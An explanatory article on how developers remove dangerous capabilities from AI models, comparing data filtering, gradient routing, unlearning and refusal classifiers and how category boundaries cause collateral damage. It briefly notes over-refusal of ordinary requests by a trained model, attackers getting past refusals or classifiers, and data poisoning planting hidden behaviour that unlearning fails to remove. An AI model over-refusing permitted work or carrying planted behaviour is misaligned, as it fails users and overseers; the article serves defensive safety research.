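# How Category Boundaries Determine the Collateral Damage of Removing a Capability from an AI Model

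## What capability removal is and where its categories come from

Capability removal means making an AI model unable or unwilling to do one chosen thing while keeping its other abilities. The chosen thing, or target skill, is usually one that a developer fears people will misuse, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or writing code that breaks into computers. Most of the work concerns large language models, which acquire their skills by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing (pretraining). Shorter rounds of training afterwards shape how they respond to people. These models don't store each skill as a separate part that an engineer could remove, so the developer has to describe the target skill first. That description, called the category boundary, is a rule, a set of labels or a score threshold that determines what counts as part of the target. Removing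 the target also tends to weaken harmless skills that fall inside the boundary or close to it.

A developer may want a model that cannot help anyone enhance a pathogen but can still help a vaccine laboratory. The two jobs share a good deal of lab work, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company judged that its model Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone building a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A separate program screened each request and passed the biology ones to a less capable model, Opus 5, including questions from people trying to understand a symptom or a lab result. In August 2026 the company redrew the boundary, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

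The vaccine laboratory gained little from this because virology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the successor model in September 2026. Anthropic kept the block on life-science research but offered vetted professionals the same model under looser rules.

### Four ways to remove a skill, and one way to block it

Data filtering happens before training. The developer labels each piece of pretraining text as target or not, removes the target text and trains the model on the rest. These labels define the category. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons using labels from a classifier, a model that sorts text into classes. In *Deep Ignorance*, by the open AI research group EleutherAI, the first label comes from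 a list of words. About 90% of documents pass, and those with two or more of the listed terms go to a classifier.

A model learns through small corrections to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. These corrections are computed from gradients. During training, gradient routing sends the corrections from text labelled as target to a reserved group of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this method to try to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer, and set those weights to zero at the end. As in filtering, labels on the training data define the category, but a missed label does less harm. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled target text mostly updates them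 too, as the same team showed with Spanish text in a bilingual model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. A vetted laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else gets it with the module off. The module does not separate vaccine virology from weapons virology, so the developer can only choose who gets both. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says that the company has not used the method in any production model. It also acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge (knowledge that serves both harm and benefit) may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

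Unlearning changes a finished model's weights to suppress or erase a capability. It uses a forget set of text that represents the target skill and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on forget text towards a random direction and keeps its activity on retain text close to where it was. The forget set defines the category, though the choice of retain set matters too. When Rathi and Radford (2026) ran RMU as a comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they used medical papers as the forget set and Project Gutenberg books as the retain set, a choice that leaves unclear what should happen to cell biology.

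Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying knowledge. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Rathi and Radford, for instance, trained models to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary instructions on other subjects. The refused examples define the category, and the model has to extrapolate when a request is unlike them.

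An external classifier screens requests or answers and blocks some of them, without removing anything from the model. Its category starts as a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The constitution lists classes of harmless content, such as recipes for mustard, and harmful content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate many example prompts and answers for each class, adds translations and imitations of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), and trains the classifier on the result.

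Changing the classifier's boundary for Fable 5 took weeks, because it meant rewriting the constitution, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. The boundary of a data filter is much harder to change after training, because the filtered text was left out of the training data and the model itself may need retraining. But Roland and colleagues point out that refusal training and classifiers leave the underlying capability intact, so an attacker who gets past them can use it.

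### Who draws the line

In the strict, older sense of "unlearning", nobody has to draw a category boundary, because the target is a list of documents. Given training data D and a precisely listed forget set F, unlearning succeeds if it produces a model that is, at least approximately, indistinguishable from one retrained on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for this sense.

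A request like "Forget how to help with bombs" includes no such list, but this looser use of "unlearning" has probably stuck by now. Someone must decide whether the model should lose only step-by-step weapon instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry, and Yoon and colleagues call this a policy decision. Their point about boundaries also applies outside unlearning, since a filter for "dangerous biology" requires the same decision.

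Companies tend to define the category with specialists. OpenAI worked with experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism to shape its threat model and usage policies, and people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and validate its evaluation data. Researchers running experiments more often borrow an existing category. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic classifier, which covers 64 topics, and gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. An article on an antibiotic that was classified under medicine would therefore have kept all its bacteriology in the training data. Roland and colleagues drew their virology text from a repository of biomedical papers and much of their nuclear physics text from a US Department of Energy archive. People built these collections to help readers find papers, so there is no particular reason to expect their boundaries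 to match those of a threat.

Most of the experiments also use a harmless stand-in for the target. Rathi and Radford removed medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous skills. Results like theirs are good evidence about how a boundary behaves but weaker evidence about how cleanly anyone could remove pathogen enhancement.

### Width and labelling unit

A category's width is how much it covers, from a single laboratory technique (narrow) to all of biology (wide). Width is separate from the labelling unit, which is the smallest piece of text that gets its own label. This unit can be a document, a sentence, a request or a token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text).

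Rathi and Radford targeted a very wide category, all of medicine, but labelled individual tokens. The label depends on context, since "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, and it can cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They either left the labelled tokens in the training text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. If an article on indoor farming mentions salmonella once, a token filter can remove those few words and keep the irrigation advice, while a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. EleutherAI chose a narrower target, hazardous biology, and filtered whole documents.

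A complaint that a filter is "too broad" may mean that its labels are too coarse or that its category covers too much, and the remedies differ. Finer labels preserve harmless text that happens to share a page with target text, but not harmless text that falls within the category itself. If the target is all of medicine, even perfect token labels would remove first aid.

### Forget, adjacent and retain sets, and the two errors

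Researchers measure the effects of a removal by testing the model on three kinds of material. The forget set covers the target, a second set covers adjacent skills (the harmless ones closest to the target), and a third covers general abilities far from it. Many papers call everything outside the target "retain" and then report the adjacent skills separately. Rathi and Radford used medical papers as the target, biology papers as the adjacent set, and papers from unrelated fields as the general set. Shilov and colleagues targeted biology, with medicine, chemistry and earth science as the adjacent subjects and culture, geography and history as the general ones. A loss of biology ability therefore counts as damage in the first study and success in the second.

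Removing a capability can go wrong in two ways. Collateral damage is any loss of performance, or any refusal, outside the target skill. Under-removal is the survival of the target skill because the category missed part of what supports it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, set limits on both before they began. The drop in retained abilities could not exceed a bound ε, and performance on the target could not exceed a threshold τ. Their programming experiments targeted the language Perl. Any drop in the share of test programs that worked had to be less than 0.10 in both Python and Bash, and any rise in the loss on general text (a measure of prediction error, explained below) had to be less than 0.05.

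Collateral damage must be measured against the target skill, not the category that stands in for it. If a developer fears pathogen enhancement and filters out all of biology, the loss of botany is collateral damage even though every label was correct. Experiments can hide this damage because researchers usually treat the category as the target. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the collapse of the models' medical knowledge counts as success, but it would be the main collateral damage for a developer who had chosen "medicine" as a convenient category for removing knowledge of poisons.

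Damage extends past the category boundary even when the labels are correct. In the Wikipedia experiment, dropping only the biology articles also made the model worse at predicting text on adjacent subjects.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

When a classifier supplies the labels, part of both errors can be counted. Suppose a collection contains 100 documents on the target skill, and a classifier flags 223 documents, 98 of which are about that skill. Its recall, the share of target documents it flagged, is 98%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are about the target, is 98 out of 223, or 44%. Filtering on these labels would leave in two dangerous documents and remove 125 harmless ones.

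Shilov and colleagues cite those two percentages for a real filter, the hazardous-biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project, and say it led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. If the 44% held across the whole corpus, more than half of the removed data was harmless.

A classifier gives each item a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it flags an item. A lower threshold catches more of the target material but also flags more harmless material. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the best F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally. A developer worried about weapons would probably favor recall, as Anthropic did when it gave its classifier a safety margin that deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign. A better classifier can shrink that margin, while moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

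### How researchers measure what is left

The most common measure is loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, which means the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Proud and Fram allow the loss to rise by 0.05 nats, which raises perplexity by about 5%. A good removal raises the loss on the forget set without changing it elsewhere.

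Loss is useful largely because it works on models too small to answer exam questions. But it is hard to interpret as an amount of skill, because each further reduction takes more training than the one before. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and the ideal for a removed subject is 0. Removals vary widely in how close they come to 0. In their experiment on children's stories, one removed topic still scored 0.61 with their method and 0.65 when they filtered out its stories, presumably because the remaining stories use most of the same language. On a similar measure, Rathi and Radford came very close to 0 for medicine. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model.

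Multiple-choice accuracy comes closer to testing knowledge, and much of the field uses such tests, including WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Scores have to be compared with chance. Blind guessing among four options gets 25%, so a fall from 60% to 25% is complete removal as far as the test can detect. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because reliably avoiding the right answer requires recognising it. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Chen and colleagues found that filtering cut their model's margin over random guessing on a harmful-capabilities test by 33%.

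The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is the goal for target requests, but refusing harmless ones is over-refusal, a form of collateral damage. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions. The model whose pretraining data they had filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, which they would have missed if they had tested it only on health questions.

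## Choosing the category: how wide, and by subject or by task

A developer can define a target skill in at least four ways. The definition can be by subject, such as virology, or by task, such as designing an experiment. It can also be by expertise, such as anything beyond an undergraduate course, or by consequence, meaning what the answer would enable someone to do.

The choice matters most for borderline requests. Suppose a developer fears an engineered outbreak, and three people write to the model. A student asks why the 1918 influenza virus spread so easily. A technician at a vaccine plant asks why recent batches of weakened measles virus have grown poorly. An engineer asks how to make a crop sprayer produce finer droplets.

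| Definition of the target | 1918 influenza | Measles vaccine | Crop sprayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: virology | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Task: designing or troubleshooting laboratory work | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Expertise: beyond an undergraduate course | Outside | Inside | Probably inside |
| Consequence: would help someone cause an outbreak | Outside | Unclear | Unclear |

Subject is the easiest thing to label in training text because it doesn't depend on who reads the document, and archives have already sorted many papers by field. But a virology category would include a student's history question about viruses, which helps nobody build anything, and would leave out the sprayer used to spread an agent, because designing one is engineering.

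Defining the target by task lets the model keep teaching students the facts of a subject. It probably also comes closer to what an attacker would lack, since practical laboratory help is harder to find than facts. But tasks cut across subjects, so removing "troubleshooting laboratory work" would also remove help with brewing and soil science. Requests are also easier to classify by task than documents are, because a request usually involves one task, while the methods section of a paper may cover a dozen.

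Limiting a model's expertise to textbook level is based on the idea that textbook material adds little to what anyone can look up. The limit harms professionals, the vaccine technician most of all.

A definition by consequence is based on the harm the developer fears. It is also the only definition that gives a good reason to include the sprayer question, because fine droplets stay in the air longer whatever they carry. But the right label depends on what else the person plans to do. Two careful people could disagree about the technician, because advice on growing a weakened virus would partly apply to a dangerous one. A classifier that screens requests can use the conversation as evidence of the person's plans, while a data filter has only the document.

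Policies in use mix these approaches. Anthropic's narrowed block on Fable 5, for instance, covered both a subject (virology) and something closer to a task (molecular design). Mixing them seems sensible because the consequence is the reason the category exists, and the subjects and tasks make it something a labeller can recognise.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

A developer may want to remove a fact, a tendency or a skill, and some of these are much easier to bound than others. A fact links particular things, as in "Paris is the capital of France", but even its boundary is unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten this fact should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King is vaguer still, since it could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or their adaptations.

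With facts, a developer can settle much of this by writing a list. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. They listed 25 facts per topic and asked about each one directly, in reverse (which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?) and indirectly, without naming the topic. A fact counted as forgotten only if no version of the question got the model to state it. They also listed what the model should keep, in 16 tiers. These ranged from the Challenger shuttle's first flight to other accidents and space missions, and included questions that only share a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep.

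The extra questions exposed failures that direct questions had missed. After the team ran RMU on a small Llama model using an older dataset, direct questions still recovered 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions raised that to 80%, and reverse questions recovered 100%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the target answers as bad ones, left 92% of the facts recoverable in reverse. That figure fell to zero when the team ran NPO on their own data, which included reverse questions and the graded list of things to keep. RMU barely improved with the new data. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) reports similar failures on reworded questions and on questions one step of reasoning away from the target.

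A tendency is a way of behaving, such as flattering users or lying to them. Removing a model's tendency to deceive people is difficult because the model must still understand deception to recognise a fraud.

A skill is the hardest to bound because it applies to cases nobody has listed. Knowing how to rescue a failing cell culture doesn't reduce to 25 facts, so any forget set is only a sample of it. A developer who trains a model to fail on that sample has to hope the model loses the rest of the skill too. The skill also shares steps with harmless work.

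### A test of whether forgetting spreads

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested that hope on 21 multiple-choice tasks, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. They reduced each question's options to the right answer and one wrong one, so that guessing would score 50%. For each task, they first trained the model on up to 1,000 questions with the correct answers. Then they trained it on the same questions again, but with an answer picked at random from the two options in each pass. Finally, they tested the model on new questions from the same task.

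They measured forgetting in two ways. The forget gap is the accuracy after forgetting minus 1/2, so a gap of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. The forget ratio compares what the model lost with what it had to lose:

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − 1/2)

A ratio of 1 means complete forgetting. A model that ends at 55% has a ratio of 0.89 if it started at 95%, but only 0.17 if it started at 56%.

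The model's answers became close to random on the questions used for forgetting, but its results on new questions from the same task varied greatly, as these scores show.

| Task | What it asks | Accuracy on new questions after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 50% |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 50% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50% |
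| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 50% |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 56% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about biomedical research | 63% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 69% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 76% |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 79% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues report that commonsense tasks resisted forgetting more than judgements about grammar and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Their scores don't fit this pattern neatly. RTE and MultiNLI both test entailment, but the model ended at 50% on one and 79% on the other. The two ARC sets both cover school science, but the model's scores on them ended 36 points apart. The team stopped training once accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%, so the scores of 50% show that forgetting extended to new questions, but not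 where accuracy would have settled with more training.

The variation persisted when the team changed the set-up. They judged the overall pattern to be similar with 100 training questions instead of 1,000, although accuracy on BoolQ after forgetting was 77% instead of 50%. They also saw much the same pattern when they taught the wrong answer every time, and when they repeated the experiment on GPT-J and the far smaller GPT-2.

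The strangest result was that, after training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess on entailment. For many tasks, training on another task's random answers hurt performance more than training on their own. How much the model forgot depended mostly on the task being tested, and much less on the task it had been trained to forget. A forget set labelled "science" could therefore leave performance on science intact and damage a task outside the category.

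The team looked for properties that would predict how far forgetting spreads. A task's difficulty did not predict it, which suggests that a boundary drawn by expertise may not match how the model works. The variation in the model's internal activity across a task's questions was a better predictor. To measure it, the researchers recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers that a layer passes on) at the end of each question, then added up the variance of each number across the questions. Tasks with a higher total tended to resist forgetting, which the team took as a sign that broader tasks are harder to forget. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covered only about twenty tasks.

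The evidence on confidence is less clear. Tasks on which the model already strongly preferred the right answer seemed somewhat harder to forget. The paper's abstract lists confidence as a weak predictor, but its conclusion lists it among the factors that do not predict forgetting. Neither confidence nor variance predicted which individual questions the model would forget. The questions it learned first tended to be the last it forgot, but the correlation was modest.

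Even the successful removals were shallow. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, could still pick out the right answers about as well as before.

A task that people have named isn't necessarily one unit inside the model. "Entailment" groups questions that look alike to us, but the model may handle them in several ways, or in a way it also uses for something else, so examples of a named task may not represent the whole task. The evidence comes from an older model, two-option quizzes and a crude method that left the knowledge in place, so we can't tell from it whether filtering the same categories out of pretraining would fail in the same way.

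Later work has separated some skills more cleanly, though partly by blocking them. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, studied school mathematics and Python coding. In a small Gemma model, they found that some neurons respond strongly to both programming keywords and numbers, so deleting "coding" neurons could hurt mathematics. The combined activity of a whole layer separated the two skills much better. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, they drew a box around the average activity for mathematics questions. When the box extended 15 to 20 standard deviations either way in every dimension, it held nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the coding ones. Their method stops the model from answering whenever a question lands inside the box. For most of the skills they tested, this cut performance on the target skill by over 80% and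 on other skills by less than 10%.

*Reveal and Release* (2025) changed the weights instead, using code the model had written as the forget set and school mathematics as the retain set. The model lost much of its coding ability and kept its mathematical ability. These results are encouraging for skills as different as coding and mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about vaccine virology and weapons virology, which share many methods.

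### Skills built from simpler skills

A skill may also depend on other skills. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks on an artificial problem. Each network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to report whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Each of four simple tasks uses its own four positions, and a composite task uses all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the simple tasks and the composite together, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the composite alone did. The networks trained on both probably work out the four simple answers first and then combine them, which is much easier than tackling sixteen positions at once.

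This suggests that a category covering only the composite skill is too narrow, because it leaves the parts in place, and a network that has the parts can learn the whole far more easily. Including the parts would make the composite much harder to learn, but it would also weaken every other skill that uses them. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that some real skills don't need such broad training. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

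They also tried to separate two families of tasks in a trained network. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep, then briefly retrained the network on that family. This retraining often restored some performance on the unwanted family too, though the effect varied with the network's random starting point. When the network's original training included a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero, the unwanted skill did not return. How entangled two skills are may therefore depend partly on how a developer trains the model.

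### Parent concepts and subclasses in image models

In image models, it is easy to see when a category is the wrong width. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. They arranged 79 everyday objects under 11 parent concepts, such as "vehicle", and added variants such as "small red car". After they erased "vehicle", prompts for particular kinds of vehicle still produced a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. The methods did best on the parent concept "indoor", where the figure was still 57% to 62%.

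So erasing a wide term did not erase what the term covers. Erasing its members worked better, provided the researchers did so one at a time. Fewer couches reappeared when they erased "red couch", "large couch" and the other variants in turn than when they erased all 63 at once. But the same methods also damaged neighbouring concepts. After the researchers erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes a method that starts from the named members, uses a language model to group them under shared parents, and then suppresses each group together.

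Forgetting one subclass raises a different problem because its siblings look so much like it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, studied classifiers that must forget one subclass and still recognise the others in the same class. They first raised the model's loss on the forgotten images, then tried to restore recognition of the siblings with a standard technique meant to hold the average loss on the forgotten images steady. The average held, but the classifier began to recognise more and more of the forgotten images, because its loss fell on those that resembled the siblings and rose on the rest. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes in the whole spread of these losses. A narrow category can contain members that are very hard to separate from what the model should keep, and these members may not be visible in an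 average score.

### What a narrow category leaves behind

The main risk of a narrow category is that it removes too little. A filter might remove every paper on pathogen enhancement but leave material on genetics, cell culture and statistics. Whether the model can work out the removed skill from what remains has to be tested for each skill.

Yoon and colleagues describe a related problem with what they call derived capabilities, meaning capabilities that training on the forget set plausibly contributed to and that extend beyond its examples. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. After unlearning, the model may fail every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach a hidden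 behaviour, is a more severe case. Unlearning often fails to remove the behaviour even when the forget set consists entirely of poisoned examples. A forget set can therefore contain exactly the right training examples and still poorly represent what the model learned from them.

The argument has limits when the aim is to remove a dangerous skill. If the remaining data is enough to teach the skill, a model retrained without the forget set will have it too, so unlearning in the strict sense will count as a success even though the skill remains. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since they treat removing the skill as a separate goal. They also accept that blocking answers is often enough when the aim is only to control what the model says. Retraining a frontier model for comparison is usually too expensive, and without that comparison it is hard to know which capabilities came from which documents.

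Two tests can help check whether the category was wide enough. One uses new problems that need the same skill but don't resemble the forget set. The other retrains the model briefly to see whether the skill comes back. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports such a recovery test on several unlearning methods, all starting from about 40% accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, so the models probably still had some of the knowledge before retraining. After short retraining on the target subject, accuracy rose under every method, though at different speeds. The test compared methods and did not vary the width of the category, but it shows that a low score straight after removal is weak evidence that the category was wide enough.

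The right width depends on what the target skill needs. If it needs knowledge that few harmless skills use, a narrow category around that knowledge could work. Developers can check this by comparing wide and narrow filters. If harmless skills commonly use everything it needs, a narrow category will leave the model able to learn the target skill, and a wide one will damage the harmless skills too. In that case the developer may do better to screen requests or restrict who can use the model.

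### A checklist for the written definition

Two people who apply the same definition to the same text should give it the same label. They are more likely to do so if the developer takes these steps:

1. State the feared outcome in a sentence, then name the subjects and tasks that stand for it. Labellers work from the subjects and tasks, and turn to the outcome when a case fits neither.
2. Say whether the target is a set of facts, a tendency or a skill. List the facts if there are any. For a skill, give examples that differ from one another as much as possible.
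3. Name the labelling unit, and say what to do with a mixed one, such as a long article with one relevant paragraph.
4. Spell out what each broad term includes. A labeller shouldn't have to guess whether "virology" covers vaccine manufacture.
5. List the closest things the model should keep, including harmless text that only shares a word with the target.
6. Replace words like "advanced" and "detailed" with something a labeller can check, such as whether the text gives step-by-step instructions.
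7. Say whether the asker's identity and purpose count, and what to assume when nobody knows them.
8. Include borderline cases with their labels and the reason for each. The influenza, measles and sprayer questions would be a reasonable start.
9. Have two people label the same sample separately, and correct their agreement for chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most text is harmless. If two labellers each mark 10% of the items as target, they will agree on 82% of all items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Two labellers who agree on 90% of the items would score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When they disagree about an item, the developer should rewrite the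 rule as well as correct the label, or the next labeller will have the same doubt.

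## Why removal damages skills outside the category, and how to estimate it beforehand

Skills share weights inside a model, so a change aimed at one skill also affects others. Unlearning by gradient ascent is the easiest case to work out. Ordinary training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on some text. Gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Most versions also take ordinary training steps on a retain set. The effect on any other skill depends on how that skill's gradient lines up with the gradients of those two sets.

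### What one step does to an adjacent skill

Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_r the gradient on the retain set and g_a the gradient on an adjacent skill. Each is a long list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A combined step of size s, with weight k on forgetting, moves the weights by s(k g_f − g_r). For a small move, any loss changes by about the dot product of its gradient with the move (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up). The adjacent loss therefore changes by about

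s(k g_a·g_f − g_a·g_r)

The part with g_f is the damage, and the part with g_r is the protection. A dot product is large when two gradients point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular.

Suppose the target is pathogen enhancement, the adjacent skill is vaccine virology and the retain set is general text. In this example, the gradient for each kind of text has length 1. The dot product is 0.6 between the vaccine and pathogen gradients, 0.2 between vaccine and general, and 0.1 between pathogen and general. The value of s is 0.01 and k is 1. If the developer adds vaccine text to one of the sets, it makes up half of that set, and the set's new gradient is the average of its original gradient and the vaccine gradient.

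| Where the vaccine text goes | Change in vaccine loss | Change in pathogen loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.006 | 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.1) = +0.007 |
| Neither set | 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.2) = +0.004 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.009 |
| Retain set | 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.35) = +0.0065 |

In this example, the model's vaccine skill suffers two thirds as much damage when vaccine text is left out of the forget set as when it is included. Moving the text to the retain set cancels the damage but slows the forgetting of pathogen text by more than a quarter, because training on vaccine text partly restores what the model is meant to forget.

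The developer can also adjust k. With the vaccine text in the retain set and k at 0.7, the vaccine loss falls by 0.0018 while the pathogen loss rises by 0.0035. Any k between 0.35 and 1 moves the two losses in opposite directions. This range narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and if they were identical, both losses would change by the same amount for any k.

The formula is a local approximation. It leaves out curvature, the gradients change after every step, and most training software rescales each weight's gradient before using it. The formula also doesn't describe data filtering, which involves no gradient step against the removed capability. A filtered model is worse at vaccine virology because it never read some of the text that would have taught it, and we can learn little about that loss from one step on a finished model.

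### Damage concentrates near the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out the effect of many steps in a case simple enough to solve. A linear regression model forgets one data point, x_f, by gradient ascent, and they compare it with a model retrained without that point. On a retained point, x_q, the extra squared error is, to leading order,

(x_q·x_f)² × c × σ²

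Here σ² is the noise in the data, and c depends on the forgotten point and on the size and number of the steps, but not on x_q. A retained point with twice the overlap therefore has four times the extra error. The overlap is squared because the model's errors at the two points are almost independent, so the unsquared term from the one-step formula raises the error about as often as it lowers it and nearly averages out.

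They also used another simple model to analyse forgetting by random labels, the approach that Zhang and colleagues used on multiple-choice tasks. Further training on the whole retain set restored the model's results on the retained examples to what retraining would have produced, but it did not do so for new points that overlapped with the forgotten ones. The last row of the table above is therefore somewhat optimistic, since a retain set protects the vaccine papers in it, but users will ask about material outside it.

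Their experiment on photographs shows how badly an average can mislead. They made an image classifier forget half of its training pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, the classifier was right on 98.6% of all retained pictures, against 99.9% for a retrained model, but on only 66.6% of the retained couches, against 99.7%. Influence unlearning, which estimates how much the forgotten examples shaped the weights and reverses that effect, did better on average (99.6%) but was right on only 74.6% of the retained couches. Those couches are roughly one in 200 retained pictures, so errors on them barely change the average.

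The retrained classifier recognised only about half of the couches in a separate test set because it had fewer couches to learn from. No unlearning method is to blame for that, so Dolgova and Stich count only the damage beyond this loss.

### Entanglement as a cause

Two gradients may overlap because the texts are alike or because of how a particular model stores what it learned. Researchers have long suspected that entanglement inside the model increases the collateral damage from unlearning, but earlier tests varied only the data or the unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

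They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of which came from biology articles. To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, the form of gradient routing that Shilov and colleagues designed for removing biology. They never deleted the reserved weights. One model had ordinary training throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

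To check that this had worked, the team recorded each model's final-layer activations on biology text and on other text, then measured how far apart the two sets were. By all three measures, separation increased with masking, most sharply between 40% and 60%.

Next they unlearned biology from every model with each of three methods: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization, and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, mostly on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights far from their starting values. They tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 nats in biology loss, which makes perplexity about 50% higher.

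| Unlearning method | Cost to unrelated subjects in the most separated models | Cost to adjacent subjects in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Slightly lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

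The adjacent subjects were medicine, chemistry and earth science. The team put them in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so they had no protection. A developer would care most about these subjects, but the evidence for them is the weakest, with a clear result for only one of the three methods. RMU did so little damage to begin with that even a fourfold reduction was small in absolute terms, and Wybitul and colleagues suspect that any differences on adjacent subjects were too small to detect. The small effect for weight divergence is perhaps unsurprising, since that method uses no biology text and so has nothing aimed at biology that could also affect related subjects.

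The paper acknowledges that it could not vary entanglement alone, because changing how a model trains may change other properties too. The most obvious one seems to be where knowledge is stored. Masking is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights, and knowledge stored in one place might be removable with less damage to other skills even if its representations overlapped with everything else. The experiment does rule out differences in the data and the unlearning method as explanations, which earlier work could not do.

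A result from larger models seems to conflict with this. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) wrote questions at graded distances from hazardous biology to test how far the damage from unlearning spread. One method, erasure of language memory, left almost the same pattern of damage in four models from different families, with 7 to 34 billion parameters. RMU's pattern was also almost the same in the two models they tried it on. They conclude that the pattern depends on the method rather than the model.

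Both findings could be true. The four models all had ordinary training on broadly similar text, so they may be about equally entangled, whereas researchers deliberately made the six Wikipedia models differ. If so, a developer who starts from a finished model would gain little by switching to another, but one who controls the training could reduce the collateral damage without redrawing the category boundary.

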